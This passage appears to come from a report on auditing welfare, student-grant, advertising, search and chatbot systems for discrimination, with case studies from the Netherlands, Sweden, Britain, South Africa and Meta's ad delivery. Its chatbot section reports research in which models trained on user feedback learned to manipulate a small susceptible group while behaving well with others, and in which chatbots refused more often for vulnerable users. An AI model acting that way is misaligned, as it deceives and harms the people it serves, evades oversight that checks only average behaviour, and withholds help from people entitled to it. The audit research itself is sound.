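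The gap between clusters is also a poor guide to the gap between the groups that matter in law. If the rule gave high-risk ratings equally often to students of every background within each cluster, the figures in the table would imply high-risk rates of about 28% for students with a non-European background and 18% for others. That 10-point gap is much smaller than the 35-point gap between cluster 3 and everyone else. The true gap between backgrounds could be larger or smaller than 10 points, because backgrounds and ratings may also be related within clusters.

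### How much the re-audit proves

The clusters were almost certain to differ, because the team built them from the same three inputs as the rule, and the score depended on nothing else apart from the small adjustment. Four types of education, five age bands and eight known distances make 160 combinations, and all students with the same combination belong to the same cluster. Anyone with the scoring table could have predicted that vocational students living near their parents would get high scores.

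The test on unused records adds little for the same reason. Sample splitting guards against chance patterns, but a fixed rule gives a new student much the same score as an earlier student with the same details. Clustering would be more useful if a model had hundreds of inputs and no table that an auditor could read.

The re-audit also could not show whether the high scores were wrong. DUO knew the true outcome only for the 3,179 students whose cases its staff had reviewed by hand. Holstege and colleagues therefore compared how often the rule rated students as high risk. That is a reasonable measure of indirect discrimination, but it does not give the false-positive rate among honest students in each cluster.

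The case is also a weak test for services that learn from engagement. DUO's rule did not learn, so its errors could not grow through retraining. The researchers tried minimum cluster sizes from 5,000 to 30,000 students, so the search could not have isolated a neglected group of a few hundred.

The most important limitation is that the team already knew whom the rule had harmed. The search found a cluster of vocational students who lived near their parents and were more often aged 15 to 18 or over 24. An auditor who knew nothing of the scandal might have concluded that the rule was working as intended. To see possible discrimination, the auditor would have had to think of comparing the cluster with data on origin, and then obtain those data. Holstege and colleagues accept that clustering alone cannot establish discrimination, and present it as a starting point for experts.

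### Sweden's benefit checks

Models that learn from past investigations offer a closer comparison, but outsiders have rarely obtained the data to audit them. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes how the Swedish Social Insurance Agency spent three years refusing requests for its code, the model's inputs and even the number of people flagged. The journalists eventually got data from the agency's supervisor, which had examined the model in 2018 and concluded that it failed to treat people equally.

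The data covered a benefit for parents who miss work to care for a sick child. In 2017, the agency investigated 6,129 people. A model selected 5,082 of them, and the other 1,047 were picked at random. From the random cases, the journalists could estimate how often each group made mistakes without the model's choices skewing the sample.

| Groups compared | Chance of selection | Chance of selection without a mistake | Share of selections that found a mistake |
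|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | More than 1.5 times as high for women | More than 1.7 times as high | 1.08 times as high for men |
| Foreign and Swedish background | Almost 2.5 times as high for foreign background | 2.4 times as high | 1.20 times as high for foreign background |
| Without and with a degree | More than 3.3 times as high without | More than 3 times as high | 1.19 times as high without |
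| Below and above median income | Almost 3 times as high below | More than 3 times as high | 1.09 times as high below |

Which group appears worst off depends on the measure. People with a foreign background were much more likely to be investigated without having made a mistake, but investigations of them were also more likely to find one. An agency that looks only at how often investigations find a mistake could conclude that the model disadvantages people with a Swedish background. The evidence is clearest for women, who did worse than men on all three measures even though they made no more mistakes in the random sample.

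The agency later designed its own fairness check. A group passes if its share of the people selected by the model is more than half and less than double its share of the random sample, and within 30 percentage points of it. A group that makes up half of applicants could therefore make up 80% of those investigated and still pass. If a group fails, the agency compares its share of selections with its share of the mistakes found, and accepts a difference of up to ten points. When the journalists applied this procedure to the 2017 data, the model passed.

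Neither audit could examine combinations such as women with a foreign background, because the supervisor supplied five separate versions of the data, one for each characteristic, and the journalists could not link them. The recorded outcome also calls for caution, because it shows whether an application contained a mistake, not whether the parent intended one. In its estimates of fraud, the agency counted any application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraudulent. The agency did not dispute the analysis, but argued that wrongful selection is no disadvantage because a person makes the final decision.

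### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Reporters had much better access in two Dutch cities. Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients a year for possible investigation. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (WIRED, 2023) describes how the city gave reporters the model, its code and its list of 315 inputs. They could then run the model on records of more than 12,000 people and see how changing a person's details changed the score. Women, parents and people who did not speak fluent Dutch tended to get higher risk scores.

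By then Rotterdam's Court of Audit, which examines the city's spending and policies, had warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city had stopped using it. People who can run a model can test combinations of characteristics that nobody listed beforehand. The Swedish data did not allow this. But the reporters tested groups they had reason to worry about, so this too was largely an audit of named groups.

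Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes with Smart Check, a simpler model meant to select new welfare applications for closer review. According to *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025), the model used 15 characteristics and left out gender and nationality. The city consulted outside experts and welfare recipients, and later gave reporters access to the models and results.

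In the city's tests on past cases, the first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. Developers largely removed this gap by weighting groups differently in the training data. But in a 2023 pilot on real applications, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did without being better at finding cases that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it.

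The pilot was short, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Even so, the pilot is rare evidence of what happens when a correction based on old cases is applied to new applicants. Its result agrees with Davis and colleagues' finding, from surgical records, that updates had unpredictable effects on groups. Amsterdam discovered the new gap only because it kept comparing named groups during the pilot.

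### Britain's fraud model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for advances, which are early payments to new claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the model came into use in 2021–22 and was trained on past claims and fraud referrals. According to DWP's technical record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department retrains the model if its performance drops or a fairness assessment finds disparities. Of the systems described here, this one probably comes closest to learning continually from the results of its own decisions.

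DWP at first told Parliament that its checks for bias had raised no concerns (the answer is on Parallel Parliament, a parliamentary tracking website). Its internal analysis of February 2024 found significant differences in referrals and outcomes for every characteristic it examined, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis became public when the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it under freedom-of-information rules. A parliamentary committee cited the charity's evidence, and DWP agreed to publish further analyses, according to the charity's own account, *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

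The next assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covered the year to March 2025 and used two measures for each group:

- the share of requests that the model flagged as high risk
- the share of flagged requests that a member of staff then refused as fraudulent

DWP considers a result good if both measures, how often the model flags a group and how often those flags are correct, differ from the comparison group in the same direction. The result for people under 35 met this standard, because the model flagged them more often than people aged 35 to 44 and was right more often. For some other age groups, it flagged people more often but was right less often. It also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, though staff refused flagged requests from both groups at equal rates. DWP decided to retrain the model and keep using it in the meantime, and described its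 concerns about discrimination as minimal.

This case has better safeguards than some of the others. Staff review a mix of flagged and randomly chosen requests without knowing which are which, so a flag cannot directly bias their judgement. DWP reports that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud, and that flagged requests that staff go on to approve typically take one extra day.

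The assessment covered fewer protected characteristics than the previous one. DWP requires answers from at least 70% of flagged claimants, and too few had answered the optional equality questions, so only age had enough data. With only one characteristic, DWP could not examine combinations, and it acknowledged that a disparity it measured for one characteristic could result from a combination.

Confirmed cases are also scarce. DWP told MPs in a letter that staff had refused about 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, says the model scores almost a million requests a year. If that rate held for all three years, staff refused about one in 400 requests after the model flagged them. A search for small groups would have to work with about 2,300 such refusals a year.

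A watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain has since had confidential access to the system. According to IMA (2026), DWP satisfied the watchdog that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model. But DUO's rule did not use nationality either. To rule out indirect discrimination, an auditor would have to compare results between groups as well as inspect the inputs.

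Public information has not improved much since. In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims machine-learning models had referred for investigation, what proportion DWP had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use such models to refer claims *directly* for fraud investigation. The answer included no rates.

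In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing another model to help choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. The department says staff will make all the decisions, but researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants. These reviews can find underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud, according to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. An audit of the new model should therefore check which claimants it overlooks as well as which it selects. If the model learned mainly to find overpayments, it might rarely select people whom DWP underpays, and their underpayments would continue.

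### Wrongful exclusion in South Africa

In South Africa, automated checks denied people a benefit altogether. The Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020, pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to people with little or no income. Regulations of April 2022 allowed only online applications and often treated the results of automated checks as final. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that the system compared applications with government databases and looked for income in bank accounts. The system could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money received on someone else's behalf.

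The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The government had estimated the target group at 18.3 million people. If that estimate was right and every recipient was eligible, the false-negative rate in 2022 was about 69%. About 8 million people now receive the grant, which would put the rate at 56%. Both rates include people who never applied, so they do not measure how many people the checks wrongly rejected.

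Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules in court. In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria found several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those on online-only applications and automated checks. It also objected to the appeals process because appeals repeated the same checks. allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) reports that the challengers cite a 33% rate of wrongful exclusion by the databases and a 99% rejection rate for appeals. If an appeal repeats the original check, its failure is no evidence that the original decision was right. An auditor who used successful appeals to estimate errors would therefore find hardly any errors.

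The court ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income threshold in line with living costs and gradually increase the grant. The government appealed. At the hearing in August 2026, the judges questioned whether online applications unfairly excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to 139 billion rand a year (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

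A group search might have helped some of the people the system rejected. If the agency had recorded the reason for each rejection and checked a random sample of cases, clustering could have picked out applicants whose only "income" was an occasional deposit. Clustering could not have found people who were unable to apply online, because they left no application to search.

### How each disparity came to light

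| Case | How the problem first emerged | What later work added |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch student grants | Journalists, from lawyers' cases | National statistics confirmed the disparity, and clustering pointed to a related group |
| Sweden | The supervisor's comparison of named groups | Journalists tested more measures of fairness |
| Rotterdam | A warning from the city's Court of Audit | Reporters ran the model and compared scores |
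| Amsterdam | The city's own comparison of named groups | The pilot revealed a new gap |
| United Kingdom | DWP's internal comparison of named groups | A charity's request made the results public |
| South Africa | Campaigners and applicants, who went to court | The High Court examined how the rules excluded people |

Automated searches did not find the harm first in any of these cases. Comparisons of named groups found it first in Sweden, Amsterdam and Britain, and they supplied the decisive evidence on Dutch student grants after journalists had raised the alarm. This favours auditing named groups, but the cases are a biased sample. They became known because someone already suspected discrimination against a familiar group, or because the people affected could find lawyers, reporters or campaigners. Night workers whom a service's phone calls never reach, and who don't know that other people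 get them, would not appear in such a table.

The Dutch re-audit suggests that a search could have helped, because the pattern was already in the 2014 records, nine years before journalists reported it. If DUO had clustered those records at the time and asked Statistics Netherlands who was in the worst-treated cluster, it would have had a reason to investigate the rule long before the students' lawyers did.

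## Can outsiders detect neglect? Evidence from feeds, advertising and chatbots

DUO could search its own records, but people outside a social network, search engine or advertising platform don't have that access. They can only observe what the service shows to user and advertiser accounts they control, collect data from volunteers, or use the law to request more.

### What an auditor can do without the logs

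| Method | How it works | Groups it can compare | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired advertisements | Buy two ads with the same audience, budget and timing, and compare who sees them | Groups in the platform's reports or on a list the auditor uploads | Traits that neither source records |
| Test accounts | Create accounts that differ in one detail, such as gender, and compare what appears on them | Any combination the auditor can imitate | The needs and reactions of real people |
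| Donated data | Ask volunteers to share their viewing history or install a browser extension | Any group the volunteers belong to and disclose | People who don't volunteer or have left |
| Formal data requests | Use a legal right to obtain the platform's records | Potentially any recorded group, including discovered ones | Unrecorded traits and people who never joined |

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) describes an experiment in which Google accounts set to "female" got fewer ads for high-paying jobs. The experimenters could not tell whether Google's algorithm or competing advertisers caused the difference. Test accounts also take a lot of work, and most platforms forbid them.

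Volunteers can report on what real feeds contain. For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), the Mozilla Foundation asked people to flag videos they wished they had not watched. Volunteers flagged videos at a 60% higher rate in countries where English is not a primary language. This suggests that YouTube's recommendations served those countries worse, but the volunteers chose whether to take part and what to report.

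### How identical targeting isolates the platform's choices

Advertising has produced the strongest evidence from outsiders, because anyone can buy an ad and get a report on its audience. Advertisers choose whom they are willing to reach, and the platform holds an auction each time one of those people could see an ad. Meta scores each ad by multiplying the bid by the predicted chance that the person will click or do something else the advertiser wants, then adding a rating of the ad's quality. People whom Meta expects to respond are therefore more likely to see the ad, which makes ad delivery a form of adaptive service allocation.

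An ad's audience can be uneven even if the algorithm favours no one, because more men may be online that day or other advertisers may be bidding more for women. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran the same Facebook ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at the lowest budgets and under 45% men at the highest. An advertiser with little money can reach fewer women than men because women cost more to reach.

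To rule out such causes, the team ran *different* ads at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and bidding strategy. The ads then faced the same competition, so any difference between their audiences had to come from how Facebook treated their content. Facebook reported its users' gender but not their race, which the team worked out like this:

1. Take public voter records from North Carolina, which list each voter's race and address.
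2. Upload Black voters from one set of regions and a similar number of white voters from another.
3. Run all the ads to this combined audience at once.
4. Use Facebook's report of where people saw each ad to infer their race.
5. Where regional tastes could matter, as with housing, repeat the test with the regions swapped.

About a tenth of the audience turned up outside the chosen regions, so the team could not infer their race.

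In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber job ads, 85% female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75% Black for taxi job ads. Audiences for different housing ads ranged from about 51% to 72% Black.

These differences did not depend on how viewers reacted. The researchers made photographs 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When they targeted the whole country, the audience was about 60% men for ads with invisible "masculine" pictures and about 45% men for ads with invisible "feminine" ones. Facebook's software had evidently classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

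More men may be qualified for lumber work, which could explain why Facebook shows them the ads. To control for qualifications, Imana and colleagues compared ads for jobs with the same requirements but different workforces. Drivers for the pizza chain Domino's were 98% male, while more than half of those for the grocery service Instacart were female. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a more male audience than the Instacart ad. The team found no significant difference on LinkedIn, but their smallest ads got only about 340 views. A comparison of two ads that small would miss a true gap of seven or eight percentage points about half the time.

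The same design can detect racial differences in ad delivery. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) paired for-profit colleges, which enrol more Black students, with public colleges and ran an ad for each. With neutral pictures, the for-profit ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six tests, and the difference was significant in five. With pictures from the colleges' own advertising, the gaps grew, in one case from 7 to 11 percentage points. Here the harm may fall on the group that sees more of the ad, because other research links for-profit colleges to lower earnings and more loan defaults.

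### Meta's correction and its cost

As Imana and colleagues note, earlier audits of housing and job ads supported the legal action that led Meta to change its system. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the government's June 2022 complaint alleged that Meta's delivery of housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. Meta settled and in 2023 introduced the Variance Reduction System (VRS) for housing ads, then voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads. The Justice Department said court oversight would run until 27 June 2026.

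VRS compares each group's share of an ad's views with its share of *all* ad views by the eligible audience in the previous 30 days:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of | eligible share − delivered share |

If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience but the ad's views are 40% male and 60% female, the variance is 10%, because a tenth of the views would have to move from women to men to match the audience. Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) adjusts its bids to close such gaps. Among ads with at least 1,000 views, the settlement requires a variance of at most 10% for 91.7% of ads by gender and 81% by estimated race.

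Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested VRS from outside by running the same ad with and without a "housing" label. They advertised hair products, golf, colleges, insurance and financial services rather than housing, because Meta can reject housing ads that lack the label. Without VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender had less room to improve, since it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without VRS.

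The researchers could not see the eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with VRS. This made those ads likely to appear close to the target. The test is convincing evidence that VRS moves the audiences of very different ads towards a similar racial mix, but weaker evidence that this mix is the one the settlement requires.

VRS made the proportions fairer, but it also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost per person reached by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups lost access. VRS also changed that ad's audience little when the team labelled it as a job or credit ad. The audience was 55–60% Black with those labels, compared with 60–65% without VRS and 43–44% with the housing label. This result comes from one ad shown to three audiences, but it suggests that Meta's voluntary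 extension of VRS to job and credit ads was much weaker than the court-supervised version for housing ads.

The settlement's measure counts views, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. It also gives every ad above the minimum size the same weight, so Meta could exempt the largest ads and still comply. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, exempting the largest 19% would have left 79% of views uncorrected. Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta used this loophole, but the official reviewer receives only totals from Meta and cannot run independent tests.

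The researchers tried a simpler remedy, splitting a $20 budget equally between separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For the same money, this reached more people than VRS did in the vast majority of comparisons, in every racial and gender group. However, someone must first name the groups and know who belongs to them.

### Users whose group is unknown

Splitting an advertising budget by gender can exclude people whom the platform has not classified. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with an American state agency that used Google ads to promote its help for small businesses. Google labels users as male, female or unknown, but does not let advertisers target the unknown users alone. If an agency runs one campaign for men and another for women, unknown users see neither. Earlier research suggests that these users are more likely to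 be poor or non-binary, so splitting the budget to make outreach fairer could exclude people who already receive less of it.

Over 31 weeks, a Google advertising campaign set to maximise clicks delivered 55.0% of its views to men, counting only views where the viewer's gender was known. Men clicked more often. A second campaign, set to reach people who would go on to use the website's resources, had an audience that was 48.6% male. In that campaign, women were slightly more likely to use the resources, so clicks were a poor proxy for interest in the help itself.

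The researchers then alternated two arrangements for six weeks. One paired a campaign for women with a campaign for men and unknown users, and the other moved unknown users to the women's campaign. For the click-maximising ads, the male share of views was 52.2% in the single-gender campaigns and 54.7% in those that included unknown users. Corpus and Koenecke count both as reductions from 55.0%, but the fall to 54.7% is well within the margin of error. The male share of spending fell more, from 56.3% to 53.2%. The better argument for the method is that it could still reach unknown users and cost less than targeting by gender alone.

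Leading audits leave unknown users out of their calculations. Corpus and Koenecke also omit them from their main measure, because the agency had no expectation of how many it should reach. Counting their views would be easy, but without a comparison figure nobody can tell whether the campaign neglected them.

### Satisfaction with search and recommendations

Companies that run search engines can compare many more groups, but their logs record behaviour, which differs between groups for many reasons. Suppose 90% of searches for a known website end in a successful click, compared with 50% of searches about an illness. If 80% of older people's searches and 40% of younger people's are for known websites, and the rest are about illnesses, their success rates will be 82% and 66%. The gap is 16 points, although the search engine serves both groups equally well on each kind of search.

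Mehrotra, Anderson and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem in *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, using data from Microsoft's Bing. They compared people who had made the same searches in similar circumstances, and used statistical models to separate satisfaction from differences in habits. After these adjustments, they found only a small difference by age and no clear difference by gender. Comparing raw engagement would have exaggerated the problem. In another service, the same comparison could hide a problem if a neglected group made easier requests.

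*All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018) instead tested how well standard algorithms predicted the music and films people had chosen. Accuracy differed by age and gender, but smaller groups did not always get worse recommendations, so an auditor cannot assume the smallest group is the neglected one. Both studies are old and examined groups the researchers had named in advance.

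### When attention can harm

Most studies of exposure treat being selected as a benefit. Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Exposure*, consider services in which AI agents start conversations on their users' behalf, which some recipients welcome and others resent. They used a survey of 2,499 people on a dating platform to estimate how likely each was to welcome contact from another person's agent. Women were less willing on average, by 0.30 standard deviations. For each group, the study calculates

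unwanted contacts per member = share of the group contacted × average chance that a contact is unwelcome

Suppose a service contacts 100 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women, and 30 of the men and 50 of the women don't want to be contacted. The contact rates are equal, but women bear 1.7 times the burden of unwanted contact. If the service instead contacted the 120 most willing men and the 80 most willing women, each group might receive 39 unwanted contacts, so equalizing the burden would mean contacting more men than women. The study proves that contact rates and burdens can both be equal only if the people selected from each group are equally willing on average, assuming that an unwanted contact does the same harm in either group.

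| Share of all users contacted | Women's contact rate ÷ men's, if only willingness counts | Ratio that equalises unwanted contact | Women's unwanted contacts ÷ men's, if contact rates are equal | Welcome contacts lost by equalising contact rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 2.3% |
| 25% | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.29 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.2% |

Equalising contact reduces engagement so little because the men it drops and the women it adds are about equally willing to engage. An operator who watched only total engagement would barely notice the change, even though it could leave women with far more unwanted messages than men.

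Inaccurate scores can have a similar effect. When a service contacts only the highest scorers, random errors push extra members of a group over the cut-off, including many who don't want to be contacted. In a simulation, doubling the error in women's scores raised their contact rate from 62% to 90% of men's, which would make the service look fairer to an outsider counting contacts. But women's unwanted contacts also rose, from 73% to 161% of men's.

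The errors in the real scores were almost the same for women and men, so the survey does not show that this has happened. The figures also come from what people on one platform said they would welcome, and no service used them to contact anyone. In a further simulation, a service learned people's willingness from their responses and kept women's total unwanted contacts within about 3% of men's, but it had to know who was a woman to do so.

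### Chatbots

Outsiders can test a chatbot by asking it the same question while changing what it is told about the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) did this with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They put short user biographies before factual questions and found that answers were less accurate for people described as less educated or less fluent in English, and least accurate for people described as both. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer about 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

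Training on user feedback can make a model treat a small group differently without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest, so a check of average behaviour could easily miss the problem. Both studies used invented users and models that developers have since replaced, so they show what to test for in current chatbots but not how often such problems occur.

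### Data access and the limits of the list

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to study real users. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must publish an archive of their ads, with the targeting choices and the number of people reached, but they do not have to break down the audience by traits the advertiser did not target. Qualified researchers can also ask for publicly accessible data. Platforms have resisted this, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to this data.

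Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU, including discrimination. With this data, outsiders could run the group searches they have so far been unable to run. But applicants must specify and justify the data they need, and a platform can ask for changes to the request to protect security or trade secrets. None of the audits described above used internal data obtained this way.

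Without such data, outside audits mostly test named groups because their methods require it. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) explains that an auditor chooses paired ads by first guessing which group the algorithm will favour, and must then know which recipients belong to that group. Small budgets also limit what audits can detect. The ads in the VRS tests averaged about 1,500 views each, so a group that made up 1% of the audience would account for about 15 views per ad. A larger budget would help only with traits that someone has recorded. North Carolina's voter file lists race, gender, age and address, but an auditor could not use it to find people who work at night or share a phone.
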